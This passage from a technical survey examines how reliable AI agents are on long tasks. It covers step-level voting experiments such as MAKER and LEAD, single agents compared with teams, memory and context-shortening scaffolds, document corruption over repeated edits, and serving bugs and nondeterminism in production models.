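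The formula is probably too pessimistic for small batches, because it assumes that a ten-move call costs ten times as much as a one-move call, although the operator has to send the instructions only once. It also assumes that accuracy per move stays the same in longer replies, which makes large batches look better than they are.

If a task has 1,000 steps and the system gets each step right 99% of the time, a single run has a 0.004% chance of being entirely right. If the system votes on each step until one answer leads by two votes, it succeeds 90% of the time and uses about as much computation as two runs. If it votes on complete runs instead, it needs about 23,000 runs to produce one correct run on average. Most of the failed runs contain hundreds of correct steps, but a vote at the end can't combine correct steps from different runs. Voting on each step corrects a mistake before the next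 step depends on it.

Small steps aren't enough on their own. Voting at every turn hardly helped in the running-sum task, where the model had to answer without written reasoning. In MAKER, the model wrote several hundred tokens of reasoning about each simple move, so its errors were usually occasional slips.

### Choosing a model and solving the puzzle

Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues measured each model's error rate on a random sample of moves. This was easy because the strategy determines the correct position before and after every move, so the calls could run in parallel. The table shows some of the costs projected in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* for a 95% chance of success.

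| Model | Error rate per call | Lead needed | Price per million output tokens | Projected cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-oss-20B | 3.6% | 6 | $0.20 | $1,700 |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 0.22% | 3 | $1.60 | $3,500 |
| o3-mini | 0.18% | 3 | $4.40 | $9,400 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 5.7% | 6 | $1.70 | $14,600 |
| Kimi K2 | 3.9% | 6 | $3.00 | $22,900 |
| gpt-4.1-nano | 35.7% | 29 | $0.40 | $41,900 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.4% | 12 | $5.00 | $71,200 |

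OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model, made slightly fewer mistakes than gpt-4.1-mini, which doesn't reason before it answers. But both need a lead of three votes, and o3-mini's tokens cost almost three times as much. For a lead of two to be enough, o3-mini would have to make only about one mistake in 4,500 calls, an eighth of its measured rate, and it would still cost more than gpt-4.1-mini.

The price per token was also a poor guide to the total cost. The smallest model in the same family, gpt-4.1-nano, costs a quarter as much per token as gpt-4.1-mini, but its projected total cost was 12 times as high. The open-weight model gpt-oss-20B had the lowest projected cost. The researchers used gpt-4.1-mini instead because OpenAI's service had been more dependable than the one hosting gpt-oss-20B, which matters in an experiment with millions of calls.

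With gpt-4.1-mini and a required lead of three votes, MAKER made all 1,048,575 moves correctly, at a projected cost of about a third of a cent per move. At the measured error rate, the formula gives a 99% chance of an error-free run with a lead of three, but only 0.6% with a lead of two. Three votes were enough to decide the great majority of moves, and the number still undecided fell exponentially with each further round. A simpler rule that accepts the first answer to reach three votes, whatever its lead, would also have solved the puzzle correctly.

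### The move that took 18 votes

Move 10,241 was by far the hardest. The smallest disk had just moved, and the only legal move with another disk was to put disk 2 on disk 13. In some replies, the model read the list of disks on one peg from the wrong end. It mistook disk 14, at the bottom, for the top disk and moved disk 13 onto it.

Three answers competed for this move, and the right one led by three after 18 votes, so it had received only 8 to 10 of them. If every move had the same 0.22% error rate and the errors were independent, a vote this close would almost never happen, even in a million moves. In this position, the model was wrong about half the time.

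The vote was also a little lucky, because the two wrong answers counted as different answers and split the wrong votes. Both made the same illegal move, but they put disk 13 at different ends of the list when writing down the new position. When the researchers sampled more replies after the decision, the correct answer's lead kept growing.

If the model usually gets a step wrong, requiring a larger lead makes the vote less likely to be correct. The table shows the chance that the vote gets one step right, assuming all wrong replies agree.

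| Accuracy on this step | Lead of 3 | Lead of 10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 99.9% | over 99.99% |
| 60% | 77% | 98% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 23% | 2% |

A single move that the model gets right only 40% of the time would ruin most million-move runs, however well the model did on the other moves, and average accuracy would not reveal it. Meyerson and colleagues ran gpt-4.1-mini twice on 10,000 sampled moves, and it got none of them wrong both times. That is good evidence that its errors weren't mostly concentrated on a few moves, but a sample of that size has only about a 1% chance of including any particular move.

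Red-flagging helped mainly by reducing errors of this kind. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were right only around 90% of the time, while shorter ones had error rates of about one in 1,000. In one long reply, the model wrongly counted three legal moves when, according to the instructions, there could be only one, and it repeated the same reasoning until it ran out of tokens. Long replies were too rare to change the average error rate much. But when the researchers counted the moves whose first two votes were both wrong, they found far more than the one or two that independent errors would produce, especially if a program repaired badly formatted replies. Discarding those replies lowered the number. Meyerson and colleagues also suggest rewording the prompt between votes or using different models, but they tested neither in this run.

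### A puzzle on which the vote fails

Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, later tested step-level voting on a puzzle in which hard steps are common. In Checkers Jumping, two rows of n pieces swap places by sliding and jumping, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. The prompt again included the strategy, each call asked for one move, and a move needed a three-vote lead to be accepted. The table gives the share of runs that OpenAI's o4-mini completed without a mistake.

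| Pieces on each side | Moves | One reply per move | Voting with a lead of 3 | LEAD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 11 | 143 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| 12 | 168 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| 13 | 195 | 0% | 0% | 76% |

This puzzle takes fewer than 200 moves, far fewer than the 20-disk one, but the model's error rate was above 50% on a few moves. On the Towers of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, the same model's error rate didn't exceed 8% on any move. Results with GPT-5.2 make it even clearer that length wasn't the problem. With voting, it completed 96% of runs with 16 pieces on each side but none with 15, although the 15-piece puzzle is 33 moves shorter.

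LEAD, the method of Pushkin and Abbé, gives the model a little more context when a move looks difficult. It collects several replies for the next move and accepts the answer if they all agree. If they don't, the model repeatedly writes out the next eight moves, sometimes starting from the current position and sometimes from the one before. LEAD then settles the disputed move by a vote across these sequences. A wrong move may cause a contradiction a few moves later, which the model can detect and correct. Starting a sequence with a correct move also makes further correct moves more likely, the reverse of self-conditioning.

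So the smallest step isn't always the best one. The cost formula favours single moves because it assumes that all moves are equally hard and that context never helps. LEAD also still accepts a wrong move if all the first replies agree on it. The comparison doesn't fully test MAKER, because the plain voting method didn't include red-flagging, though Pushkin and Abbé doubt that red-flagging would catch mistakes that a model makes confidently.

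### What the puzzle makes easy

The obvious objection to the million-step result is that a few lines of ordinary code solve the Towers of Hanoi perfectly and at almost no cost. Pushkin and Abbé cite evidence that models which fail to work through such a puzzle move by move can write a program that solves it. Meyerson and colleagues reply that they use the puzzle to test whether a system of language models can carry out a very long series of steps, not to produce solutions. They also address the objection that real projects can survive a few mistakes, answering that some safety-critical systems can't and that a strict test exposes rare errors a more forgiving one would miss.

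These replies justify the puzzle as an experiment, but an operator should still use code wherever code can do the job. Voting is more useful for steps that need a language model and have one definite answer, such as reading the amount due from differently worded invoices.

The researchers also gave the system its plan. *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), an article from the Cognizant lab behind MAKER, acknowledges that the system carries out a known plan and says the next step is to apply the same principles to generating ideas, planning and verification. Meyerson and colleagues took a first step with multiplication. Some agents split a problem into two simpler ones, while others voted on the proposed splits, solved the parts and combined the results. With enough votes, the system solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with two six-digit numbers, more than gpt-4.1-mini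 solved on its own. The system had to work out how to divide each problem, but each still had only one right answer.

### Voting in less structured work

The system in *The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) splits a job into small actions and gives each one to several different models. Because answers to business tasks rarely match word for word, it groups the replies by meaning and accepts the largest group. If the vote is close, it collects more replies. The team works at Lyzr, a company that sells agent software, and reports tests on financial documents, customer-support routing and contracts.

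They calculate that if each reply has a 5% error rate, five votes reduce it to 0.11%, and up to 13 votes reduce it to 3.4 errors per million. They claim a 14,700-fold improvement in reliability over a single agent, at 80% lower cost. Dividing 5% by 3.4 per million gives the same 14,700, which suggests the improvement was calculated rather than measured. Confirming such a low error rate would take hundreds of thousands of checked actions. The main calculation assumes that errors are independent and that models rarely agree on the same wrong answer. Grouping replies by meaning is also risky, because two contract summaries can be very similar and differ only in a date.

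Patel and colleagues also define each small action as having a single correct output that someone can check objectively. Much open-ended work doesn't divide into such actions. Two good plans for a research project may have nothing in common, so a lack of agreement between them is weak evidence about their quality.

Even where there is one right answer, different models can make the same mistake. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but the vote couldn't show which one. Pushkin and Abbé found that different models had trouble with largely different moves in their puzzle, so mixing models might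 work better there.

*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) gives a standard formula for how much correlation weakens a vote. If N votes have an average correlation of ρ with each other, they are worth about as much as

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent votes. With ρ = 0.3, 15 votes are worth about 2.9 independent ones, and no number of votes is worth more than 3.3. Voting can still succeed despite a high correlation if the wrong answers are scattered over many values and the right ones coincide, as often happens in mathematics.

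When agents can only approve or reject something, their wrong votes can't scatter across different answers, because any two wrong votes are the same. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) measured how errors correlate among 20 open-weight models and several commercial ones on yes-or-no decisions like whether a program is correct. The best number of approvals to require depends on these correlations, which can differ between sound and faulty work. An operator who wants to use voting for such decisions therefore needs enough examples of work known to be sound and work known to be faulty to show how often the models are wrong together.

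## When extra agents, memory and tools help or hurt

In a vote, every copy of the model answers the same question. A developer can instead divide the task among several agents, or give an agent a notebook or more tools. These additions use tokens and change what the model sees before it acts, so they can raise or lower an agent's success rate.

### One agent or a team

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In an independent team, the agents work separately, and a program joins their results without comparing them. A centralized team has a coordinator that hands out subtasks to the other agents and checks their results. In a decentralized team, the agents discuss their results until they agree. A hybrid team has a coordinator and some direct discussion between the agents.

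The researchers tested these arrangements with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the newest being GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Across six benchmarks, they tested 260 combinations of model, arrangement and benchmark. Every arrangement had the same tools, prompts and reasoning-token budget, which averaged about 4,800 tokens per task, so each agent in a team had fewer tokens than an agent working alone.

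| Benchmark | Single agent | Independent team | Centralized team |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | about 55% | 63.1% |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | 62.9% | about 56% | 62.1% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | about 21% | 31.9% |
| PlanCraft (making items in Minecraft) | 56.8% | 17.0% | 28.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 52.2% | 44.4% | 50.6% |
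| Terminal-Bench (command-line work) | 34.4% | 35.0% | 27.8% |

The paper's headline gain of 80.8% and loss of 70.0% are relative. In absolute terms, centralized teams gained 28 percentage points on Finance Agent, and independent teams lost 40 points on PlanCraft. Decentralized teams did best on WorkBench (66.4%) and BrowseComp-Plus (34.7%), but only by about three points. Across all benchmarks and teams, the relative change averaged −0.3%.

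The run records suggest why the two extremes differ. A single agent on PlanCraft can make a stone wall in three steps: look up the recipe, place the materials and craft the wall. A centralized team gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, although only the crafting needed to be done separately. On Finance Agent, one agent could read the news about a merger while another searched company filings and a third studied the effect on operations, and none of them had to wait for the others.

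The budgets may have been less equal than intended. Single agents and centralized teams had almost the same overall success rate, but single agents had about three times as many successes per token. The teams must therefore have used about three times as many tokens, which makes their losses look worse and their gains less impressive. The results for SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench are also imprecise, with only 20 tasks per combination and a typical margin of error of 20 points either way.

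An operator who can afford a strong model for only part of a centralized team should probably use it for the workers. On BrowseComp-Plus, strong workers with a weak coordinator did better than weak workers with a strong coordinator in all three model families.

### What an error amplification of 17 means

Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times, decentralized teams 7.8 times, hybrid teams 5.1 times and centralized teams 4.4 times. These figures are estimates of how much extra work errors caused, based on the tokens in the run records. They can't mean that independent teams fail 17 times as often, because single agents already failed more than half the time.

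The paper also defines amplification in terms of failed tasks:

amplification = (1 − team's success rate) / (1 − single agent's success rate)

In the paper, the overall success rate was 37.0% for independent teams and 46.6% for single agents. Their failure rates were therefore 63.0% and 53.4%, a ratio of 1.18, which means independent teams failed 18% more often. Centralized teams had a success rate of 46.3%, which gives a ratio of 1.01 to single agents' failures. On individual benchmarks, the ratio ranged from 0.57 for centralized teams on Finance Agent, where coordination prevented many failures, to 1.92 for independent teams on PlanCraft.

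The larger, token-based figures don't explain much about success. Once the researchers' statistical model accounted for other properties of a team, such as its efficiency, error amplification had no significant effect (p = 0.66). Each arrangement also had just one amplification value for all six benchmarks, so it is hard to separate the effect of amplification from the other differences between arrangements.

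There is better evidence that checks between agents remove some mistakes. Teams that used a coordinator or discussed their work made 22.7% fewer factual errors than single agents on average, and 31.4% fewer on Finance Agent, where numbers are easy to verify. Teams whose agents worked independently had no such check and made slightly more errors than single agents. But coordination also introduced misunderstandings and conflicting assignments, at a rate of 1.8% in centralized teams and 12.4% in hybrid ones.

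### Predicting when a team will help

The researchers fitted a formula with 20 parameters to predict each combination's success rate from the model's ability, the number of tools, the single agent's success rate and measures of coordination. When they left out some combinations and predicted them from the rest, the formula explained about 37% of the variation (a cross-validated R² of 0.373). A version with only model ability, number of tools and number of agents reached 0.360, so the detailed measures of coordination added very little.

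The full formula also scored worse than all three simpler versions on the Akaike information criterion, although the paper describes it as the best. The criterion penalizes a formula for extra parameters, and lower values are better. The full formula scored −236.3.

The formula was more useful for ranking arrangements than for predicting success rates. It picked the best of five arrangements for 87% of the combinations left out of the fitting, compared with 20% for a random choice. These combinations came from benchmarks that the formula had been fitted to, and it predicted success rates much less well on a new benchmark.

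Kim and colleagues also propose that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. A better single agent leaves fewer failures for a team to prevent, but the team still has the overhead of coordination. This rule matched the results for 94% of the 16 pairings of a model with SWE-bench Verified or Terminal-Bench. However, decentralized teams outperformed single agents on WorkBench, where single agents already succeeded on 62.9% of tasks, and centralized teams did worse than single agents on Terminal-Bench, where single agents succeeded on only 34.4%.

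The statistical support for the threshold is also weaker than the paper suggests. After the researchers allowed for having only six benchmarks, the single agent's success rate still predicted how well a combination would do, but that mostly shows that some tasks are easier for both. The evidence that extra agents help less on tasks a single agent already does well became only tentative.

Whether a task divides into independent parts probably matters at least as much. The paper gives Finance Agent and PlanCraft almost the same complexity score, yet teams did much better than a single agent on Finance Agent and much worse on PlanCraft. But the two benchmarks also fall on opposite sides of the 45% threshold, so comparing them can't show which explanation is right.

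### A notebook that didn't help

Long tasks produce more information than an agent can easily track, so an obvious remedy is to let it write notes. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, tested this with ten open-weight models on 396 tasks in software, web research and document processing. The tasks would take a person from under five minutes to over two hours. Each model attempted every task three times with each of two scaffolds, which produced 23,392 completed runs.

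The plain scaffold was an ordinary agent loop. The memory scaffold added a tool for saving notes and put all of them into the model's instructions on every turn. To compare partly finished work, the researchers scored each run by the share of subtasks completed, weighted by importance.

| Model | Long tasks, plain loop | Long tasks, with notes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
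| Kimi K2.5 | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.36 | 0.28 |

On tasks of more than half an hour, the notes helped none of the ten models. The researchers rated six as worse and four as about the same, and the average score fell by about 0.05. Saving a note takes a step, and each note makes all later prompts longer, so the notes used up part of each run's limit of 70 steps or 120,000 input tokens.

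The plain loop also kept the conversation history, so most notes repeated information already in the model's context. The experiment is good evidence against adding a notebook to a full history, but it didn't test notes that replace a history too long for the context window.

### Do stronger models break down more often?

Khanal and colleagues also report that two of the strongest models broke down most often. On tasks of over two hours, they detected a "meltdown" in 19% of DeepSeek V3's runs and 13% of MiniMax M2.5's. They suggest that stronger models try more ambitious strategies, which they sometimes lose control of. But the pattern isn't general, since Kimi K2.5 and GLM-4.5 Air were also among the four best models and had rates of only 4% and 0%.

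The way they detected a meltdown makes this explanation doubtful. A program looked at the last five tool calls and calculated their entropy, a measure of how evenly the calls are spread over different tools:

H = −Σ p × log₂(p)

Here p is the share of the calls that went to each tool. The program reported a meltdown when H rose above 1.711 bits and was higher than it had been five calls earlier. H is 0 when all five calls go to the same tool, 1.52 when two tools are called twice each and a third once, and 1.92 when the calls go to four different tools. An agent therefore "melts down" if it uses at least four different tools in five calls after a less varied stretch.

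An agent that lists a directory, reads a file, searches the web and runs a program could meet that definition while working sensibly. The definition would also miss an agent that keeps calling the same tool, although looping is one of the behaviours the measure is supposed to detect. DeepSeek V3 and MiniMax M2.5 may have had higher rates because they used more varied tools, which would also explain why they scored so well.

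### Twenty edits to the same document

An agent's mistakes can accumulate in the documents it edits, as well as in its notes and messages. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) studied what happens to a document that a model edits many times. Its benchmark from Microsoft Research, DELEGATE-52, has 310 sets of real documents from 52 fields, including accounting, music notation and crystallography.

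The researchers avoided the need for a reference answer by pairing each edit with its reverse. For example, a model splits an organization's accounts into one file per type of expense, then merges the files back in date order. If it makes no mistakes, the result matches the original. A program for each field compares the contents, so in a recipe, changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg doesn't affect the score, but changing it to 800 g lowers it. Each edit starts in a new session, so errors can carry over only through the document, not through conversation history.

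After ten pairs of edits, or 20 edits in total, Gemini 3.1 Pro's documents scored 80.9%, Claude Opus 4.6's 73.1% and GPT-5.4's 71.5%. The average loss was about 25% for these three models and about 50% for all 19. The exception was Python code, which 17 of the 19 models preserved almost perfectly.

Scores after two edits were a poor predictor of scores after 20. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 both scored about 91% after two edits, but after 20, GPT-5 had fallen to 48.3% and Kimi K2.5 only to 64.1%. The losses also didn't build up at a constant rate. GPT-5.4 lost 5.7% in the first two edits, and losing the same proportion every two edits would have left it at 56% after 20 instead of 71.5%.

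Most of the damage came from a few large failures. Drops of at least ten points in a single pair of edits accounted for about 80% of the total loss, and 55% of GPT-5.4's runs had at least one such drop by the end. Large losses are easier to manage than frequent small errors, because an operator who keeps old versions and compares them after each edit has a reasonable chance of noticing them. Missing content is the easiest kind of loss to spot, but the strongest models more often left content in place and got it wrong.

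The researchers expected tools to help, because an agent with tools can change one line instead of writing out the whole document again. They gave four GPT models a simple scaffold for reading files, writing files and running code.

| Model | Score after 20 edits, no tools | Score after 20 edits, with tools |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 71.5% | 68.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.1% | 63.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 60.5% | 52.1% |
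| GPT-4.1 | 49.5% | 40.4% |

All four models did worse with tools. They read two to five times as many input tokens, and they often wrote files out themselves instead of using code. GPT-4.1 used code for only 10% of its edits, compared with 45% for GPT-5.4, which lost less. Laban and colleagues also excluded edits that a short program could do by itself, such as sorting a spreadsheet, and tools help most with those. A basic set of tools therefore doesn't automatically protect a document, but a scaffold designed for precise edits might do better.

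Removing unneeded documents helped more than adding tools. Each session normally included documents that were related to the task but that the model didn't need for the edit. Without them, GPT-5.4's final score was 77.8% instead of 71.5%, although the difference after two edits was only 0.4 points.

### Small cells and a misleading average

In other experiments, a shorter context hurt performance. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) tested nine mostly older models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, on artificial tasks with 2 to 32 dependent steps. In three of the tasks, the model received instructions to update account balances, track a variable or edit a string. In the fourth, it had to call a tool at each link of a hidden chain to find the next one.

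Across the six open models, which ranged from 1.2 to 671 billion parameters, larger ones had somewhat higher per-step accuracy. The correlation with the logarithm of size was 0.36, so size accounted for about 13% of the variation. With so few models, this correlation could easily be due to chance.

The results on the hidden chain show how little data there is for any one model.

| Model | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
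| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 7% | 13% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 100% | 87% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 27% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 100% | 20% | 7% |

All the published success rates are multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests 15 runs per cell. At 16 steps, the smallest model in the table would then have succeeded five times and a much larger model in the same family twice, a difference that means very little. The fall between 2 and 16 steps is much clearer, and it doesn't follow the smooth decline of the p^t law. If Qwen2.5-72B's per-step accuracy stayed constant, its 87% success rate at eight steps would imply about 76% at 16.

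Mittal also projects how agents would do on longer benchmarks, giving an average per-step accuracy of 0.61 and a projected success rate of 42% for eight-step tasks. But 0.61^8 is about 2%, so the projection makes sense only as an average of separate curves for different models and tasks. Suppose half the model-task combinations had a per-step accuracy of 0.99 and the other half 0.23. The average accuracy would be 0.61, and the average success rate at eight steps would be 46%. Almost all the successes would come from the first half, and neither 0.61 nor 42% would describe any actual agent.

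### When a shorter context helps and when it harms

Mittal ran the three instruction tasks in three versions to separate the effect of the number of steps from that of context length. The normal version gave the model the whole conversation, the shortened version gave it only recent turns and a record of the current state, and the third gave it all the instructions at once.

Doubling the number of steps multiplied the odds of success by about 0.64 with the full conversation, 0.50 with the shortened one and 0.67 when all instructions were given at once. Going from 2 to 32 steps therefore cut the odds to about 17% of their starting value with the full conversation and 6% with the shortened one. Mittal concludes that the number of steps, not the length of the context, causes the decline, and warns operators against cutting the context to save money.

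The warning is sound, but the conclusion is too strong, because the shortened version also removed the model's earlier work. If a model needs that work, shortening the context will hurt even if a long context is itself harmful. In the running-sum task, removing old turns helped because the latest total held everything the model needed.

McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues (2026), in *Three Roles, One Model*, found both help and harm within one scaffold. They ran an unmodified Qwen3-8B on a single 24-gigabyte graphics card and tested it on AppWorld, a simulation of nine everyday apps. The model often lost login credentials it obtained earlier, or called an app's functions with the wrong arguments and then kept guessing.

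The scaffold used the same model in three roles. A summarizer shortened a long history but had to copy credentials and app outputs word for word. The main agent read the summary and wrote code for the next action. A corrector then revised the code, using only the code, the apps' documentation and the latest result. Hiding the history from the corrector kept it from repeating the main agent's mistaken reasoning.

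| Version of Qwen3-8B | Tasks completed without the scaffold | Tasks completed with the scaffold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full precision, 12,000-token context | 5.4% (9 of 168) | 8.9% (15 of 168) |
| Weights rounded to 4 bits, 32,000-token context | 3.0% (5 of 168) | 5.9% (10 of 168) |

The completion rate rose by about two thirds in the first version and doubled in the second. But these gains amount to only six and five tasks, each attempted once, and the confidence intervals overlap. In the 4-bit version, the corrector alone added three tasks and the summaries added two more. A larger model would help far more, judging by the 48.8% that GPT-4o reached in AppWorld's original evaluation, so the scaffold is mainly of interest to people who can't run or rent a larger model.

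Hiding the history from the corrector hurt performance on the hardest tasks. The corrector sometimes needed a credential or user number from an earlier step and invented one. The 4-bit model completed only one hard task without the corrector, and it failed that task with the corrector. One task is weak evidence, but the invented values show how missing information can cause an error. McClendon and colleagues suggest giving the corrector a few verified values from the history instead of all of it.

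Cutting the context helps when what remains is enough to choose the next action correctly. In the million-step experiment, the puzzle position is enough to choose the next move. A summary may be enough for the next call to an app if it includes the exact credentials, but not if it mentions a login and leaves out the password. It can be hard to tell which details will matter before the task is finished, especially in research or debugging.

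Suppose an agent makes an error in 2% of steps with its full history and in 1% with a short summary. If the summary also loses something essential in 0.5% of steps, the 50% horizon rises from 34 steps to 46. If it instead loses something essential in 2% of steps, the horizon falls to 23 steps.

A record can contain everything an agent needs and still be wrong. In the document experiment, every session started with the complete document and no history of earlier mistakes, which should have prevented self-conditioning through the conversation. The damage accumulated anyway because it was in the document itself. An agent that works from a short record therefore needs a way to check it, such as a program that recalculates account balances or compares a new version with the original.

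## Serving faults that make the same model less reliable

An agent can have a well-trained model and an accurate record of its work and still fail because the servers run the model incorrectly. These faults can be too rare for chat users to notice but frequent enough to ruin long runs.

### How a rare fault shortens long runs

Suppose a serving fault spoils 0.1% of steps at random, and the agent can't recover from a spoiled step. The probability that a run of t steps has no spoiled steps is 0.999^t, which is about 90% for 100 steps and 37% for 1,000 steps.

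The same fault costs a good model more than a weak one.

| Per-step accuracy without the fault | 50% horizon without the fault | 50% horizon with the fault |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | 69 steps | 63 steps |
| 99.9% | 693 steps | 346 steps |
| 99.99% | 6,931 steps | 630 steps |
| 100% | unlimited | 693 steps |

With a 99.9% accurate model, removing the fault doubles the horizon. Keeping the fault but switching to a model with a tenth of the error rate raises the horizon slightly less, to 630 steps.

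### Anthropic's three bugs of August 2025

In August and early September 2025, three overlapping bugs on Anthropic's servers made Claude's answers worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes each bug.

Starting on August 5, a routing error sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for an upcoming version with a million-token context window. At first it affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests over its servers made the error more common, and in the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16%. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server.

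The routing was also "sticky", so follow-up requests tended to return to the same server. If each request had an independent 0.8% chance of being misrouted, 55% of runs with 100 requests would have included at least one misrouted request. If every run stayed on one server, only 0.8% of runs would have been affected, but at every step. The actual pattern was somewhere between these two cases.

On August 25, a faulty setting on some servers started giving high probabilities to tokens that rarely fit the context. Thai or Chinese characters appeared in answers to English questions, and obvious syntax errors in code. The bug affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 for about four days and Sonnet 4 for about nine. Anthropic doesn't say what share of requests it affected.

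The remaining bug came from an attempt to fix an older one. A server normally picks each token at random from the most probable candidates. Some parts of this calculation used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit numbers, so they could give different results for which token was most probable, and that token sometimes disappeared from the candidates. Anthropic added a workaround in December 2024, then removed it when it rewrote the code in late August 2025. Removing it exposed a fault in a fast, approximate method for finding the top candidates, which returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations. Anthropic confirmed the bug in Haiku 3.5 and suspects that it also affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3.

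### Why the evaluations missed the bugs

Anthropic admits that its evaluations didn't capture the decline users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. The evaluations were also noisy. If a fault spoils 0.8% of answers on a benchmark where the model normally scores 80%, the score falls by about 0.6 percentage points. Each version of the system would have to answer around 31,000 questions before the drop was twice its standard error.

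Such a fault should be much easier to detect in long agent tasks. If it affected 0.8% of steps at random and the agent never recovered, success on 100-step tasks would fall from 80% to 36%. In practice, agents recover from some errors, so the drop is smaller. This helps users but makes the fault harder to notice for the people who could fix it.

Privacy rules limited which conversations Anthropic's engineers could read, and the symptoms differed between platforms. The routing error peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's Bedrock service, and the other two bugs didn't affect outside platforms. When complaints jumped on August 29, Anthropic didn't immediately connect them to that day's routing change.

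Anthropic corrected the routing, rolled back the faulty setting and replaced the approximate method with an exact one that uses 32-bit numbers. It also developed evaluations that more reliably distinguish working systems from broken ones, and promised to run quality tests continuously on the servers that customers use.

### Faults in the software around the model

The next serious decline in quality at Anthropic came from Claude Code itself, while the servers ran the models correctly. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which Anthropic published in April 2026, traces the decline to three changes.

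In March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because some users were waiting too long for answers. It reversed the change a month later, after users said they preferred better answers. In April, it instructed the model to write at most 25 words between tool calls. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm, but one evaluation in a broader set run later showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic removed the instruction after four days.

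The third change was meant to make resuming a session cheaper by deleting the model's older reasoning once if the session had been idle for more than an hour. Because of a bug, Claude Code instead deleted that reasoning on every later turn. The agent kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools. Similarly, the model in Pai and Xian's MD5 experiment looped or gave up when it lost its earlier reasoning. The bug also saved no money, because each deletion forced the servers to reprocess text they would otherwise have kept ready.

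The fault got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests and Anthropic's own use of the product. Fortune (2026) reported that by then some customers had canceled their subscriptions and an executive at AMD had called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks".

*Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that OpenAI investigated user complaints about its coding agent Codex and found several small problems rather than one large fault. Some older hardware gave slightly worse results, so OpenAI stopped using it. A bug in under 0.25% of sessions made the model switch languages in the middle of an answer. Performance also fell each time Codex replaced a long conversation with a summary, which was happening in a growing share of sessions.

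An outside test can help settle such complaints. Tech Trenches' *Your LLM Fallback Covers One Failure in Three* describes LiveNerf, a public tracker that tests Claude Opus 5.5 on the same 78 hard questions every day. It showed no change up to October 23, 2026, the day before a widely read post asked whether the model had become "dumber". But LiveNerf always uses the same reasoning effort, so it would not have detected the March change to the default effort.

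### Why the same prompt gives different answers

A server without bugs can give different answers to the same prompt, even with random sampling turned off. Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab explained the main cause in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025).

Computers round the result of every addition, so the order of a sum can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100, each 0.4 disappears in rounding and the total is 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total rounds to 101. A model does billions of such sums for each token. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can decide which one the server picks, and the rest of the answer builds on that token.

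The order of the sums depends on how many requests the server processes together (the batch size). Batch size varies with the load on the server, according to the article (quoted in Willison, 2025). One user's answer can therefore change because other people are sending more requests. The article rejects the more common explanation, that parallel processors finish their work in an unpredictable order, because a typical pass through a model hardly ever adds numbers in a way that depends on which processor finishes first.

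Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,000 identical runs produced 80 different outputs. All the outputs matched once the basic operations were rewritten to add numbers in the same order at every batch size. Morph, which sells models for editing code, says full repeatability adds about 34% overhead.

Making a server perfectly repeatable does not make a model's answers correct. A model that misreads a date will still book the wrong flight, and will do so every time. Repeatability is more useful for finding faults. If two servers should give exactly the same answer, a single different token shows that something is wrong, whereas on ordinary servers the difference could be harmless rounding. Anthropic's engineers had this difficulty with the approximate method, because the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

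### Kimi K2 on other companies' servers

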